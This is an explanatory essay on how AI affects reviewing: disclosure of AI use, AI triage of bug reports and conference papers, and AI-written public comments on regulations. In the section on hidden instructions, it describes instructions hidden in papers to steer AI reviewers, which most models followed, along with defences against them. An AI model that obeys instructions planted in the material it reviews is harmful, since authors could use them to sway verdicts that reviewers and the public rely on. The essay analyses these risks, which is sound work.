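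Careful people are also more likely to admit to using AI, because someone who has checked their report can answer the questions quickly and has less reason to lie. If maintainers then give declared AI work extra scrutiny, they spend it on the reports that need it least.

To encourage disclosure, the maintainers of Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, have a policy that promises no penalty for using AI but lets them reject a pull request if they suspect the author hid it. This lowers A almost to zero, so even a small chance of getting caught makes disclosure the better choice. But someone who wrote the code unaided can't easily prove it, and software that detects AI-written text also makes mistakes.

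Reviewers may also penalise disclosure without meaning to, though this seems to depend on how used to AI they are. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, whereas a junior job title lowered both. Many participants may have missed the AI label, since only 12% of the written feedback on code with that label mentioned AI. In an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

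AI reviewers can create a similar incentive. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that every model tested gave a paper a lower rating if a statement named an AI as the author, but not if the statement mentioned AI help with writing, code or research. An author who expects an AI reviewer therefore has a reason to describe extensive AI use as mere assistance.

Disclosure rules can still be useful. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Chen and colleagues found more disclosure in projects with explicit AI policies, and a truthful statement can help a reviewer decide where to look. But a project that mainly wants to save review time can ask everyone for the same tests or demonstration, so that nobody gains by hiding how they did the work.

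## AI triage: letting software decide what people read

Even when every submission comes with tests or a demonstration, someone has to decide which ones deserve a full review. AI triage gives part of that decision to software, which can influence which submissions people read, in what order, and how closely.

### Four tasks under one name

"AI triage" can mean any of four tasks:

- Authorship detection estimates whether an AI system wrote the submission.
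- Duplicate removal looks for earlier submissions about the same thing.
- Soundness prediction estimates whether the submission is what it claims to be.
- A first review gives people a written critique to work from.

One product may do several of these. HackerOne's *We're Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program* describes a tool that estimates how likely a report is to be valid and lists similar reports. *Hai Triage* describes the company's paid triage service, in which human analysts oversee AI agents that check for duplicates and for reports about systems the programme doesn't cover.

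Removing duplicates is the least risky task because a copy of the finding remains, but it saves limited time. A triager for Node.js receives 20 to 40 reports a week, and usually three to five duplicates on top of those, according to Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026). At those rates, removing every duplicate would cut the reading by 7% to 20%.

Software can also compare a report only with the records it has. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a research survey, cites a finding by Dong and colleagues that developers fix a substantial share of real vulnerabilities without any visible report. If an agent reports one of those fixed vulnerabilities as new, a search for duplicates may find no match.

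### Why authorship is a poor guide to soundness

Almost all the reports that the Node.js triager receives are now AI-written, so the triager learns very little about a report from knowing that AI wrote it. According to the bug bounty platform Intigriti, experienced researchers increasingly use AI in the research itself, not just to write it up.

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 reports are valid, and that AI wrote 95% of the valid reports and 98% of the invalid ones. A team that discards every AI-written report keeps seven or eight valid reports and 17 invalid ones, so it loses nearly all the real findings and still reads mostly invalid reports. AI authorship was a better sign of a bad report when mainly careless people used AI, but even then, filtering on it penalised careful people who used AI to help with their English.

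ICLR 2026 therefore used authorship detectors to direct reviewers' and chairs' attention, but let people decide on penalties. In November 2025, it announced that it would act against a suspected paper only if an area chair or a more senior colleague found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

ICLR ran two AI detectors on all of the more than 75,000 reviews it received. It told area chairs only about reviews that both detectors classed as entirely AI-generated, and the chairs treated this as one sign of quality among others. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews and their mistakes were unrelated, requiring both flags would cut about 600 false alarms to six. The detectors probably misjudge some of the same reviews, so the real reduction would be smaller.

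ICLR also searched papers for references to publications that don't exist, which are a fault no matter who wrote the paper. Software extracted the references and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references, then the programme chairs checked them all, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected the papers with confirmed fake references and let authors appeal.

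This procedure protected authors but took considerable time from senior people. It also led to no action on most AI-written text. Pangram estimated that 9% of submissions were more than half AI-generated, which would be about 1,750 papers. ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers for all reasons combined.

ICML made the same distinction when it caught 506 reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) stressed that ICML was not judging the quality of the flagged reviews.

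### What a 90% filter does

Soundness prediction estimates whether a report is valid, which is what reviewers want to know. Suppose a filter passes 90% of valid reports and stops 90% of invalid ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 reports at two different shares of valid reports, roughly those of curl in mid-2025 and in its earlier years.

| | 50 valid reports | 150 valid reports |
|---|---|---|
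| Reports people read | 140 | 220 |
| Valid reports among them | 45 | 135 |
| Valid rate of what people read | 32% | 61% |
| Valid reports lost | 5 | 15 |

At the lower rate, about two-thirds of what people read is still worthless, because the filter passes 95 of the 950 bad reports and 45 of the 50 good ones. At two hours per report, it still saves 1,720 hours of reading, but it loses five real findings, or one for every 344 hours saved. At the higher rate, it loses one for every 104 hours saved.

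A filter does not stop the workload from growing. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, wrote in *Needle problem?* (2026) that good and bad bug bounty submissions had both increased tenfold. If 10,000 reports arrive and 500 are valid, the same filter passes 1,400 reports and rejects 50 valid ones.

### Who bears the false rejections

Ellis also wrote that bounty programmes had built their triage queues never to miss anything, and that this approach was failing. A filter will miss some valid reports, but the team that installs it mostly notices the hours it saves. When that happens, the researcher loses the reward and perhaps some reputation, and the software's users remain exposed to the flaw.

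Good researchers may also stop reporting. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, said organisations were taking far longer to review legitimate reports, which was destroying the feedback that keeps top researchers engaged. A crude automatic gate can have the same effect. TechSpot reported that Apple's new limit on reports initially blocked a team that was trying to submit five of the more than 50 exploits it had found in three weeks.

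To find out what a filter loses, a team has to review some of what it rejects. If the filter rejects R reports, and people fully review a random n of them and find k valid, the estimated number of valid reports lost is

Rk/n

When valid reports are rare, this takes a large sample. In the example with 50 valid reports, the rejected pile holds 860 reports, five of them valid. Reviewing a random sample of 100 would take 200 hours, and more than half the time the sample would contain no valid reports. With that result, the filter could still, at 95% confidence, have rejected about 23 valid reports and passed only two-thirds of the valid ones. A team that sampled 100 reports from each of twelve such piles would find about seven valid ones, enough for a rough estimate.

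The people who review the sample shouldn't know that the software rejected those submissions, or they may read less carefully. Appeals are also useful, but they are a poor substitute for sampling because they reveal only the mistakes that someone contests.

### How well bounty tools predict soundness

*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 9,942 published HackerOne reports, 86% of which were valid. GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, accepted 91% of the valid reports in the test set but rejected only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, lower than that of a program that calls every report valid.

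They then gave GPT-5 up to three similar past reports, along with the reason for any rejection. They tested this only on reports of leaked information. GPT-5 stopped 86% of invalid reports, up from 29%, and passed 89% of valid ones, up from 87%. If 50 of 1,000 reports were valid, reviewers would have to read about 181 reports instead of 715. The test used reports that people had chosen to publish, so a live queue could be harder to filter.

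Companies that run bug bounties have also found that a model needs to know the product to triage reports. Nitu writes in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, on the software company Splunk's site, that a generic model can summarise a report but can't reliably triage it, because many reports describe intended behaviour and the report alone doesn't show that it's intended.

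Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* is the most detailed public account of a working system. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, and a senior engineer typically needs 30 to 60 minutes to review each one, or 27 to 53 hours a week in total. HackerOne's own AI screens the reports first. An AI agent then works through eight steps, the most important of which is to identify a realistic attacker and determine whether they would gain anything they don't already have. A second agent makes its own assessment before it sees the first one's analysis.

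About 70% of reports fail at this stage. When the analysis recommends it, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on an isolated machine that shuts itself down after 30 minutes. About half of these attempts confirm the flaw. An engineer makes the final decision. A typical report costs about $2 to process.

Elastic's system agreed with engineers' past decisions on 85% of 764 reports. If the engineers had rejected about 70% of those reports, a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them 70% of the time. Elastic had tuned the system's rules on its whole history of over 3,300 reports, so the 85% figure may also overstate the system's accuracy. On a smaller sample, engineers had accepted 52% of the reports the agent recommended before tuning and 68% of those it recommended afterward. Elastic does not appear to have published how many valid reports the agent rejected. It has promised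 figures from live use.

Two filters in a row also lose more valid reports than either would alone. If HackerOne's screening and Elastic's agent each passed 90% of valid reports independently, only 81% would pass both. Engineers can recover valid reports that Elastic's agent rejects, provided they don't simply approve its recommendation.

The platforms' own claims are harder to assess. HackerOne says its AI agent cut the time to validate a vulnerability by 56% among early adopters, according to Security Boulevard's *HackerOne Adds AI Agent to Validate Vulnerabilities* (2026). HackenProof, another platform, handles 70% of submissions without a human and aims for 85% by the end of the year, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). Both figures measure saved work, and a filter that discarded reports at random could save just as much. Outside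 reviewers could test the claims by checking a random sample of rejected reports.

### AI reviews at conferences

AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every paper that reached full review in its 2026 round a clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced 22,977 reviews in under a day for less than $1 each. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and each paper still had at least two human reviewers.

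To test the system, the team had a model insert 783 errors into published papers, one at a time. The system detected 64% of them, while a single request to the same kind of model detected 43%. The system found 76% of errors concerning correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance. The test did not measure how often the system criticised something that was fine.

The organisers also collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to contain errors and to focus too much on minor issues. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. The survey was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, so these figures may overstate support for AI reviews.

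The pilot shows that software can write a useful review at very low cost, but not that this saves anyone's time. The AI review added to what people had to read, and some respondents complained that its length made more work for them. AAAI's system would pass Herbert Simon's test for saving attention only if its reviews replaced some human reading.

At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviews rather than papers. It looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, then privately suggested changes. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) randomly chose which reviews received this feedback to measure its effect.

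Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The update rate is still 22% if it includes, as unchanged, the reviews that were selected for feedback but never got any, mostly because they needed none. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the updated one in 89 of 100 cases, though they saw only reviews where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions. Papers whose reviews received feedback were accepted slightly more often, 32.3% against 30.8%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

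This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey, and it comes from a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. But the model improved reviewing without reducing the amount of it. Reviews, authors' replies and reviewers' answers all became longer.

### Writing for the filter

Submitters who know what software rewards can supply it without improving the work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them, and some recommended acceptance even after raising concerns about integrity.

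Liu and colleagues' own contribution is a theoretical model of how authors and reviewers might adapt to each other. Authors choose between work designed for acceptance and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between careful checking and judging by cheap signs of merit, with or without AI. In their numerical example, careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of the others, and reviewers who use cheap signs do the reverse. Exploratory work also takes more effort. If y is the share of reviews based on cheap signs, the advantage of writing for acceptance is

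−0.1 + 0.4y

measured as a fraction of what an acceptance is worth. Writing for acceptance therefore pays once y exceeds a quarter. As more authors do it, the load on reviewers grows, and once over half of authors have switched, cheap reviewing pays as well. Each side then gives the other a reason to continue. The venue accepts as many papers as before, but their scientific value is 40% lower.

Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The 40% loss follows from their assumption that a paper written for acceptance is worth 60% as much as an exploratory one. Still, the model shows that such a trap is possible and that a small audit may not undo it. With their numbers, independent careful review would have to cover more than 75% of submissions to guarantee an escape from the trap. Paying reviewers enough to check carefully would also work.

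Vulnerability reports are less exposed to this problem if the triage system tries to reproduce the flaw. Someone who tailors a report to pass that filter has to include a working demonstration, which the team wants anyway. There is no equivalent test for a paper's significance.

### Hidden instructions, deference and unusual work

A submission can also contain text that is hidden from people but meant for an AI reviewer. To catch reviewers who broke its rules, ICML hid instructions in papers that would leave a recognisable trace in an AI-written review. Agarwal and colleagues reported that most models followed these instructions over 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline. Authors could also hide instructions to try to influence a verdict.

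ICML's penalty for authors who try this can extend to every paper by any of the offending paper's authors, according to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues. Elastic instead limits what a manipulated agent can do. Its agent can't contact anyone outside or close a report, and a person reads its analysis before acting. Neither measure guarantees that the analysis is right, so a person who relies on it too much could still be misled.

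It is uncertain how much people rely on such analyses. At AAAI, only 14% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation, while 56% said it hadn't. But people don't always notice what influences them, and AAAI had deliberately left scores out of the AI reviews. A ranking has more influence than a critique because reviewers may never reach the bottom of the list. A venue could ask reviewers to record their own assessment before seeing the software's, much as Elastic's second agent does before seeing the first agent's.

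Software that learns from past decisions can also repeat reviewers' biases. Zheng and colleagues compared 259 pairs of similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. This may reflect favouritism, but some pairs came from different programmes with different rules.

Unusual work may fare worst under AI triage. Liu and colleagues' model assumes that low-effort reviewing disadvantages exploratory papers, and there is some evidence for this. In a study they cite of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o, an older model, was not. At AAAI, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of novelty and significance.

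An earlier experiment cited by Liu and colleagues found that people also mark down very novel proposals, so AI triage should be compared with real reviewers, not ideal ones. ICML has a partial safeguard that would work with human or AI reviewers. Authors with several papers rank them, and software alerts an area chair when the reviewers' scores differ greatly from the author's ranking. An unusual paper that its author ranks first of five could then get a second look.

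### When most submissions are valid

If 800 of the 1,000 reports are valid, the same 90% filter leaves people with 740 to read and loses 80 real findings. It saves 520 hours, or 6.5 hours for each finding lost, which few teams would accept. When only 50 reports are valid, it saves 344 hours for each finding lost.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a dataset in which maintainers had merged 92% of the pull requests. The models used only information available at the start, such as the length of the description and the size of the change. The best one scored 0.958 on F1, a measure that combines the share of merged pull requests a model finds with the share of its merge predictions that are correct. Predicting that every pull request would be merged scored 0.957. Of every 1,000 pull requests, 82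 were rejected, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests the model would identify about four of them.

It was somewhat better at ranking pull requests. Given one that maintainers merged and one they rejected, it ranked the merged one higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The length of the description and title were among the most useful clues, and anyone with an AI tool can change those in seconds.

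Predicting how much work each review will take would help a busy team more, since the team could plan its week or start with the quick reviews. But the models explained only 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. Much depends on who is available and how the project works. The models did not analyse what the code does, so a current AI system that reads the whole change might predict better.

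A security team with too many valid reports most needs to know which flaws are serious. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight older models to rate 240 reports whose severity companies and researchers had agreed on. With the best instructions, models chose the right level half the time, while always answering "medium" would have been right 39% of the time. Every model rated at least 45% of the reports too high, whichever instructions it was given. When the instructions included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

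The models seem to have accepted what reporters said a flaw *could* lead to, and reporters often earn more for serious flaws. Newer models may do better, though in a small follow-up one made a similar mistake by inferring that an attacker could take over an account when the report had not claimed this. When Feng and colleagues reorganised the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effects, the model's rating fell from 6.1 to 4.2 out of 10.

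Overrating is a serious drawback for a project like curl, where most reported flaws are minor. If the software ranks many of them too high, the rare urgent flaw is harder to find. Even a perfect ranking would not give the team more time to fix the less urgent flaws.

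## Public comments on regulations: when the reviewer may not refuse

US law gives the public a right to comment on proposed rules and obliges the agency to consider what people send. The agency therefore cannot ignore comments to save time, whereas a security team can decide that saving several hundred hours of reading is worth missing one real finding.

### What an agency owes a commenter

The Administrative Procedure Act sets out the process of notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency invites "interested persons" to submit "data, views, or arguments" (*Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age*, The Regulatory Review, 2021). The docket is usually on Regulations.gov. After the deadline, the agency publishes the final rule with its reasons.

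The agency must consider every relevant comment but has to answer only the significant ones. Courts generally treat a comment as significant when its point, if correct, would give the agency a reason to change the rule. The agency doesn't have to answer a comment that only says "I oppose this", but it must answer a calculation showing that it has counted the same benefit twice. It may reject even a significant comment as long as it explains why.

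If an agency overlooks a good comment, people whom the rule harms can take it to court, and it may lose the whole rule. This is a greater loss than the single fix a maintainer loses by overlooking a good pull request. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, said that some taxpayers had asked courts to overturn tax rules because the agency had not dealt with comments properly, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

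Ten thousand copies of a letter count as one argument, because comments are not votes. A single comment from an engineer who points out a mistake may matter more than all the copies.

Most measures that protect other reviewers fit badly with an agency's duty to consider public comments. A fee or deposit would charge people for using a legal right. A reputation gate would favour the law firms and trade associations that comment regularly, but the agency may need a fact known only to a small business that has never commented before. Regulations.gov also accepts anonymous comments, whose senders have no record to check. A cap of one comment per person would need identity checks, and a company with twenty objections could still put them all in one document. An agency can set a deadline, but it can't stop taking comments before then because its staff are tired, as curl did with vulnerability reports.

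Agencies can ask for evidence, and many do, but they must still consider relevant arguments submitted without it. That leaves them mainly with tools for sorting comments and checking who sent them.

### Four kinds of comment

People often use "fake comments" for four different things.

| Kind | What defines it | How an agency might detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass comment | It is one of many near-identical comments from an organised campaign | Compare the texts |
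| AI-written comment | Software produced most of the wording | No dependable method |
| Comment under a false name | The named sender does not exist | Check the identity |
| Comment without consent | The named sender exists but did not agree to it | Ask the person |

*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) uses similar categories but puts all comments falsely attributed to someone in a single one, "malattributed". Consultants wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to other agencies' procedures.

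One comment can belong to several categories, and the first two involve no dishonesty. A union member who signs a form letter is sending a mass comment in good faith. If a retired nurse asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a letter, her comment is AI-written, but the agency has as much reason to consider it as if she had typed every word. Free Press, a media policy advocacy group, objected in 2021 to treating any genuine public comments as fraudulent.

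A comment submitted under a false name can still be useful. An argument about the wording of a statute is equally good whoever signs it. But if a commenter writes "I run a rural clinic and this rule would close it", the comment's value depends on whether the commenter runs a clinic. The Regulatory Review warns that false comments can make a layperson's opinion look like an expert's, or a company's opposition look like its neighbours'.

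### The net neutrality docket, 2017

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its "net neutrality" rules, which had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster access to customers. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the repeal, a record. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

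About 8.5 million of the fake comments used real people's names and personal details without their knowledge or consent, according to Law & Crime. The investigators' report, quoted in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*, opens with a comment urging the FCC to repeal the rules, submitted in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

Millions of the fake comments came from a repeal campaign funded by the broadband industry. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) identified the group behind it as Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups. The campaign paid lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details, to find supporters. Some of these firms copied names instead of asking anyone. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly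 of the fraud, but concluded that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs.

The other 9.3 million or so used invented identities. According to the New York Attorney General, a 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit over 7.7 million of them in support of net neutrality, and an unknown party submitted another 1.6 million. Lead generators had also sent 4.6 million comments and messages that impersonated real people in more than 100 other advocacy campaigns.

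Both sides' totals contained millions of fake comments, years before anyone could have used a chatbot to write them. Anyone who treated the docket as an opinion poll would mostly have measured the output of one student's software and some marketing firms' databases. The invented supporters added very little work for an agency that answers arguments, because 7.7 million copies of a few sentences raise only a few points. The fake comments more clearly harmed the people whose names were stolen and anyone who tried to find a useful comment among the copies.

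### The South Coast air district, 2025

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected them seven to five.

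The *Los Angeles Times* used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, DC, company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology also ran the story, as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who had taken credit for the campaign, told the newspaper that the campaign had educated residents about the rules' high cost and made it easy for them to write to the board. He didn't answer questions about who had paid for it.

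The district's staff became suspicious and examined the emails' wording and metadata. They then asked roughly 175 of the named senders whether they had sent or authorised a message, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed their emails and three said they knew nothing about theirs.

Three denials are a good reason to investigate, but we can't tell from them how common the problem was. Even if staff had picked the 175 people at random, the estimated number of false emails among the 20,000 would range from about 340, if everyone who stayed silent had agreed to their email, to nearly all, if none of them had. The district said it had received too few replies to draw a definite conclusion.

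CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper's repeated requests for comment. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had told the trade publication *Campaigns & Elections* that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates, and he described the work as gruelling. If his account is accurate, about 4% of those people sent an email, and this was an ordinary campaign on a large scale.

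CiviClick's website offers AI "message assistance" for writing individual letters in place of a form letter, but the *Los Angeles Times* could not establish how the campaign had used it. Emails that AI drafted and residents approved would be genuine, while emails sent without the residents' permission would be fraudulent even if a person had written every one.

People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The agency's spokeswoman said she could not comment on that. One changed vote would have produced a tie, but the evidence doesn't show that the emails decided the outcome, because board members had other reasons to hesitate. The US Attorney for the area had threatened legal action against any ban or penalty on gas appliances. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and residents at the meeting complained about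 the cost of new appliances.

Unlike the FCC, the district is a local body, which the federal Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover. Its board consists of elected and appointed members who vote. Even if a comment has no legal weight as a vote, a politician may reasonably want to know how many constituents object. A flood of emails can therefore mislead such a board just because members see the total, even if it takes up no reviewer's time.

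### How common are AI-written comments?

The best direct measurement found very few. For Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, researchers ran every comment in two FCC proceedings through Pangram's AI detector. One proceeding concerned the move of telephone networks to internet technology, and the other concerned the licensing of satellites and space services. Of the 144 comments, the detector classed 131 as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated. The remaining 11 contained some AI text. (An AI model wrote the post that announced these results, as the institute cheerfully admitted.)

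The sample is tiny, but the choice of proceedings is a bigger limitation. Both drew comments mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which can pay lawyers to write them. The institute itself expects floods of AI-generated comments in proceedings where a campaign wants to simulate public support. Its result is decent evidence that AI had not overrun these two specialist dockets, but it provides almost no evidence about a docket like the one on net neutrality.

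A simple count of AI-written comments can be misleading because a comment may be only partly AI-written, and whether it counts depends on how the agency defines the term. The detector divided a comment from the satellite company Embratel into 17 overlapping passages. The first seven, which covered the company's background and its views on subjects such as foreign ownership, scored at most 4% for AI assistance. Later passages on more routine matters scored up to 79%. Lawyers seem to have written the parts that needed their knowledge and used AI to draft much of the rest.

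Larger dockets give weaker evidence that AI use is more common. The docket for a rule the IRS and the Treasury proposed in 2023 on reporting sales of digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, has 44,821 comments. GAO confirmed that some commenters said they had used AI. Others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder for officials to hear. IRS officials cannot identify AI-written comments, so nobody knows what share of the docket they make up.

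Such dockets are rare. GAO selected ten proposed tax rules at random and found that half had 11 comments or fewer, and only one had more than 129. IRS officials said they had enough staff to handle the digital assets docket and that the volume had not substantially delayed the rule, which Congress cancelled in 2025. So for most rules, an agency's reviewers are under far less pressure than reviewers at a popular conference, but they can't easily predict which rule will attract 40,000 comments.

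### Grouping by text

Reading 44,821 comments at two minutes each would take one person about 1,500 hours, or 37 working weeks. Most of that time would be wasted if the comments were copies. Richard Revesz, who headed the White House office that reviews regulations under President Biden, reported that software had helped one agency reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At two minutes each, not having to read the other 270,000 would save 9,000 hours.

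A common way to find near-copies is to break each comment into overlapping three-word phrases and compare the sets. If A and B are the sets of phrases from two comments, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of phrases they share divided by the number of different phrases in the two together. Suppose one person sends a 200-word form letter unchanged, and another adds a 20-word sentence at the end. If no phrase repeats, the first letter has 198 phrases and the second has those same 198 plus 20 more. J is then 198/218, or 0.91, and software that groups comments above, say, 0.8 will put the two together. A person can read the letter once and then look only at the added sentence.

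Phrase matching suited the comment campaigns of 2017. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* found that 25 distinctive phrases were enough to identify 90% of a sample of the net neutrality comments.

The method fails when AI rewords each comment. One comment might say "this rule would bury small traders in paperwork" and another "people who rarely buy or sell would have to keep far too many records". They make nearly the same point but share no three-word phrase, so J is zero. IRS officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they are all making the same point. If a campaign had reworded all 300,000 comments in Revesz's example, grouping by text might have removed hardly any of them.

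Some agencies make little use of even the older tools. The IRS has software that finds near-duplicate comments, but officials had used it on only about five proposed rules. They sometimes found it slower than reading by hand, because someone has to upload the comments and set up accounts. GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury disagreed, saying its guidelines already reflected extensive experience and were deliberately flexible. GAO answered that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on the subject.

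### Grouping by argument

Software could instead group comments by what they argue. A language model can recognise that two differently worded sentences make the same point, but an agency would need more from it than a list of topics. The software would have to:

1. split each comment into its separate claims;
2. record which provision each claim concerns, what change it asks for, and what reason and evidence it gives;
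3. group only the claims that match on all of these;
4. link every group to the original comments, so that staff can check it.

The second and third steps matter because comments on the same topic can need different answers. Suppose 5,000 people say a reporting rule is too burdensome, and one of them adds that the rule would require software developers to report information they never receive. Software that sorts by topic would file all 5,000 comments under "burden". The agency could answer 4,999 of them in one paragraph, but it might have to rewrite the rule to address the other one.

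Putting that comment in the wrong group is a much worse mistake than failing to group two copies, which wastes only a couple of minutes of staff time. Spot checks are unlikely to catch it, because a person who reads 100 random comments from the group has a 2% chance of seeing the one that matters. It would be more useful to have the software list every claim that appears in only a few comments and have staff read all of those.

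GAO tried a simpler version itself. It used a language model to summarise the public's suggestions for the IRS's 2025–2026 work plan and got five themes, including housing affordability and the taxation of digital assets. GAO noted that another approach might find more themes. Missing a theme is acceptable in a summary, but an agency that has to answer every significant comment must not overlook any of them.

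### When the comments all deserve an answer

Grouping comments reduces repetition, so it does little for an agency that receives many different, sensible objections. AI can also help people produce those objections. For example, a small charity without a lawyer can now ask a model to find the weak points in a 300-page proposal. Some participants in ACUS's work pointed out that even automated comments could be useful if they found broken links or incorrect legal citations in a proposed rule.

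An opponent who mainly wants to sue can also use AI to raise more points. People GAO interviewed were concerned that some commenters use the process to preserve arguments for court rather than to improve the rule. Suppose 50 organisations each raise four significant points, all of them different, and each answer takes three hours of research and writing. The agency needs 600 hours to respond. If AI helps each organisation find twelve such points, the agency needs 1,800 hours, and it can't save time by removing duplicates because there are none. Nobody appears to have measured whether this is happening.

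Something similar may reach local planning offices in the UK. Planning Magazine describes an AI service, first reported around September 2025, that lets a person object to housing projects and automatically sends the objection to every project under review. Officials can dismiss generic objections quickly, but if the software finds a real defect in each project, they will have much more work, and much of it will be worth doing.

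### AI sorting and the duty to give reasons

Some US agencies already use AI to read comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to sort comments by whether they support a proposed rule, oppose it or take no side. At the Department of Transportation, AI agents categorize comments and assess their sentiment. Stephen Lee reported both examples for Bloomberg in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

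Sorting comments by support or opposition is a strange priority, since the process isn't a vote. It could help officials anticipate political trouble, but it doesn't identify the comments that need an answer. A supporter may point out a serious drafting error, while thousands of opponents say only that they are opposed. Sorting by subject is more useful because it lets officials send a comment about bridge loads to someone who understands bridges.

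Former federal officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made with AI's help. The law requires reasoned decision-making, so an agency must be able to explain its actions. But people generally can't tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Lawyers writing for Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argue that rules produced by language models may be especially easy to challenge.

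Tara Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, takes this objection deeper. She imagines a housing agency that uses AI to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write the replies, with a person checking each draft before publication. The public might see fuller answers than ever before. Yet perhaps nobody at the agency would have read even the best comments in full, thought about them or discussed them with a colleague. In her view, the law treats written answers as a sign that officials have engaged with criticism, and AI can now produce the answers without that engagement. This resembles the lost signal of effort in papers and pull requests, except that here the reviewer, not the submitter, has stopped making the effort.

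An agency could also tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A manager can give an employee the same order, but the employee may develop doubts while writing the rebuttal.

Critics of the current process reply that officials often make up their minds before the comments arrive, and Aida accepts this may be true. If so, AI would replace less real deliberation than she fears. But it could still remove the chance that someone changes their mind while writing an answer.

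The objection is much stronger against using AI to write an agency's reasons than against using it to sort comments. If software groups similar comments, and officials then read the distinct arguments and write their own replies, the agency can explain its decision without knowing how the software works. But the software could still cause officials to miss a significant comment. Even a fairly accurate filter carries this risk, and one missed comment might be enough for the agency to lose in court. The question seems largely untested, and IRS lawyers said they would have to assess whether AI analysis of comments meets the legal requirements.

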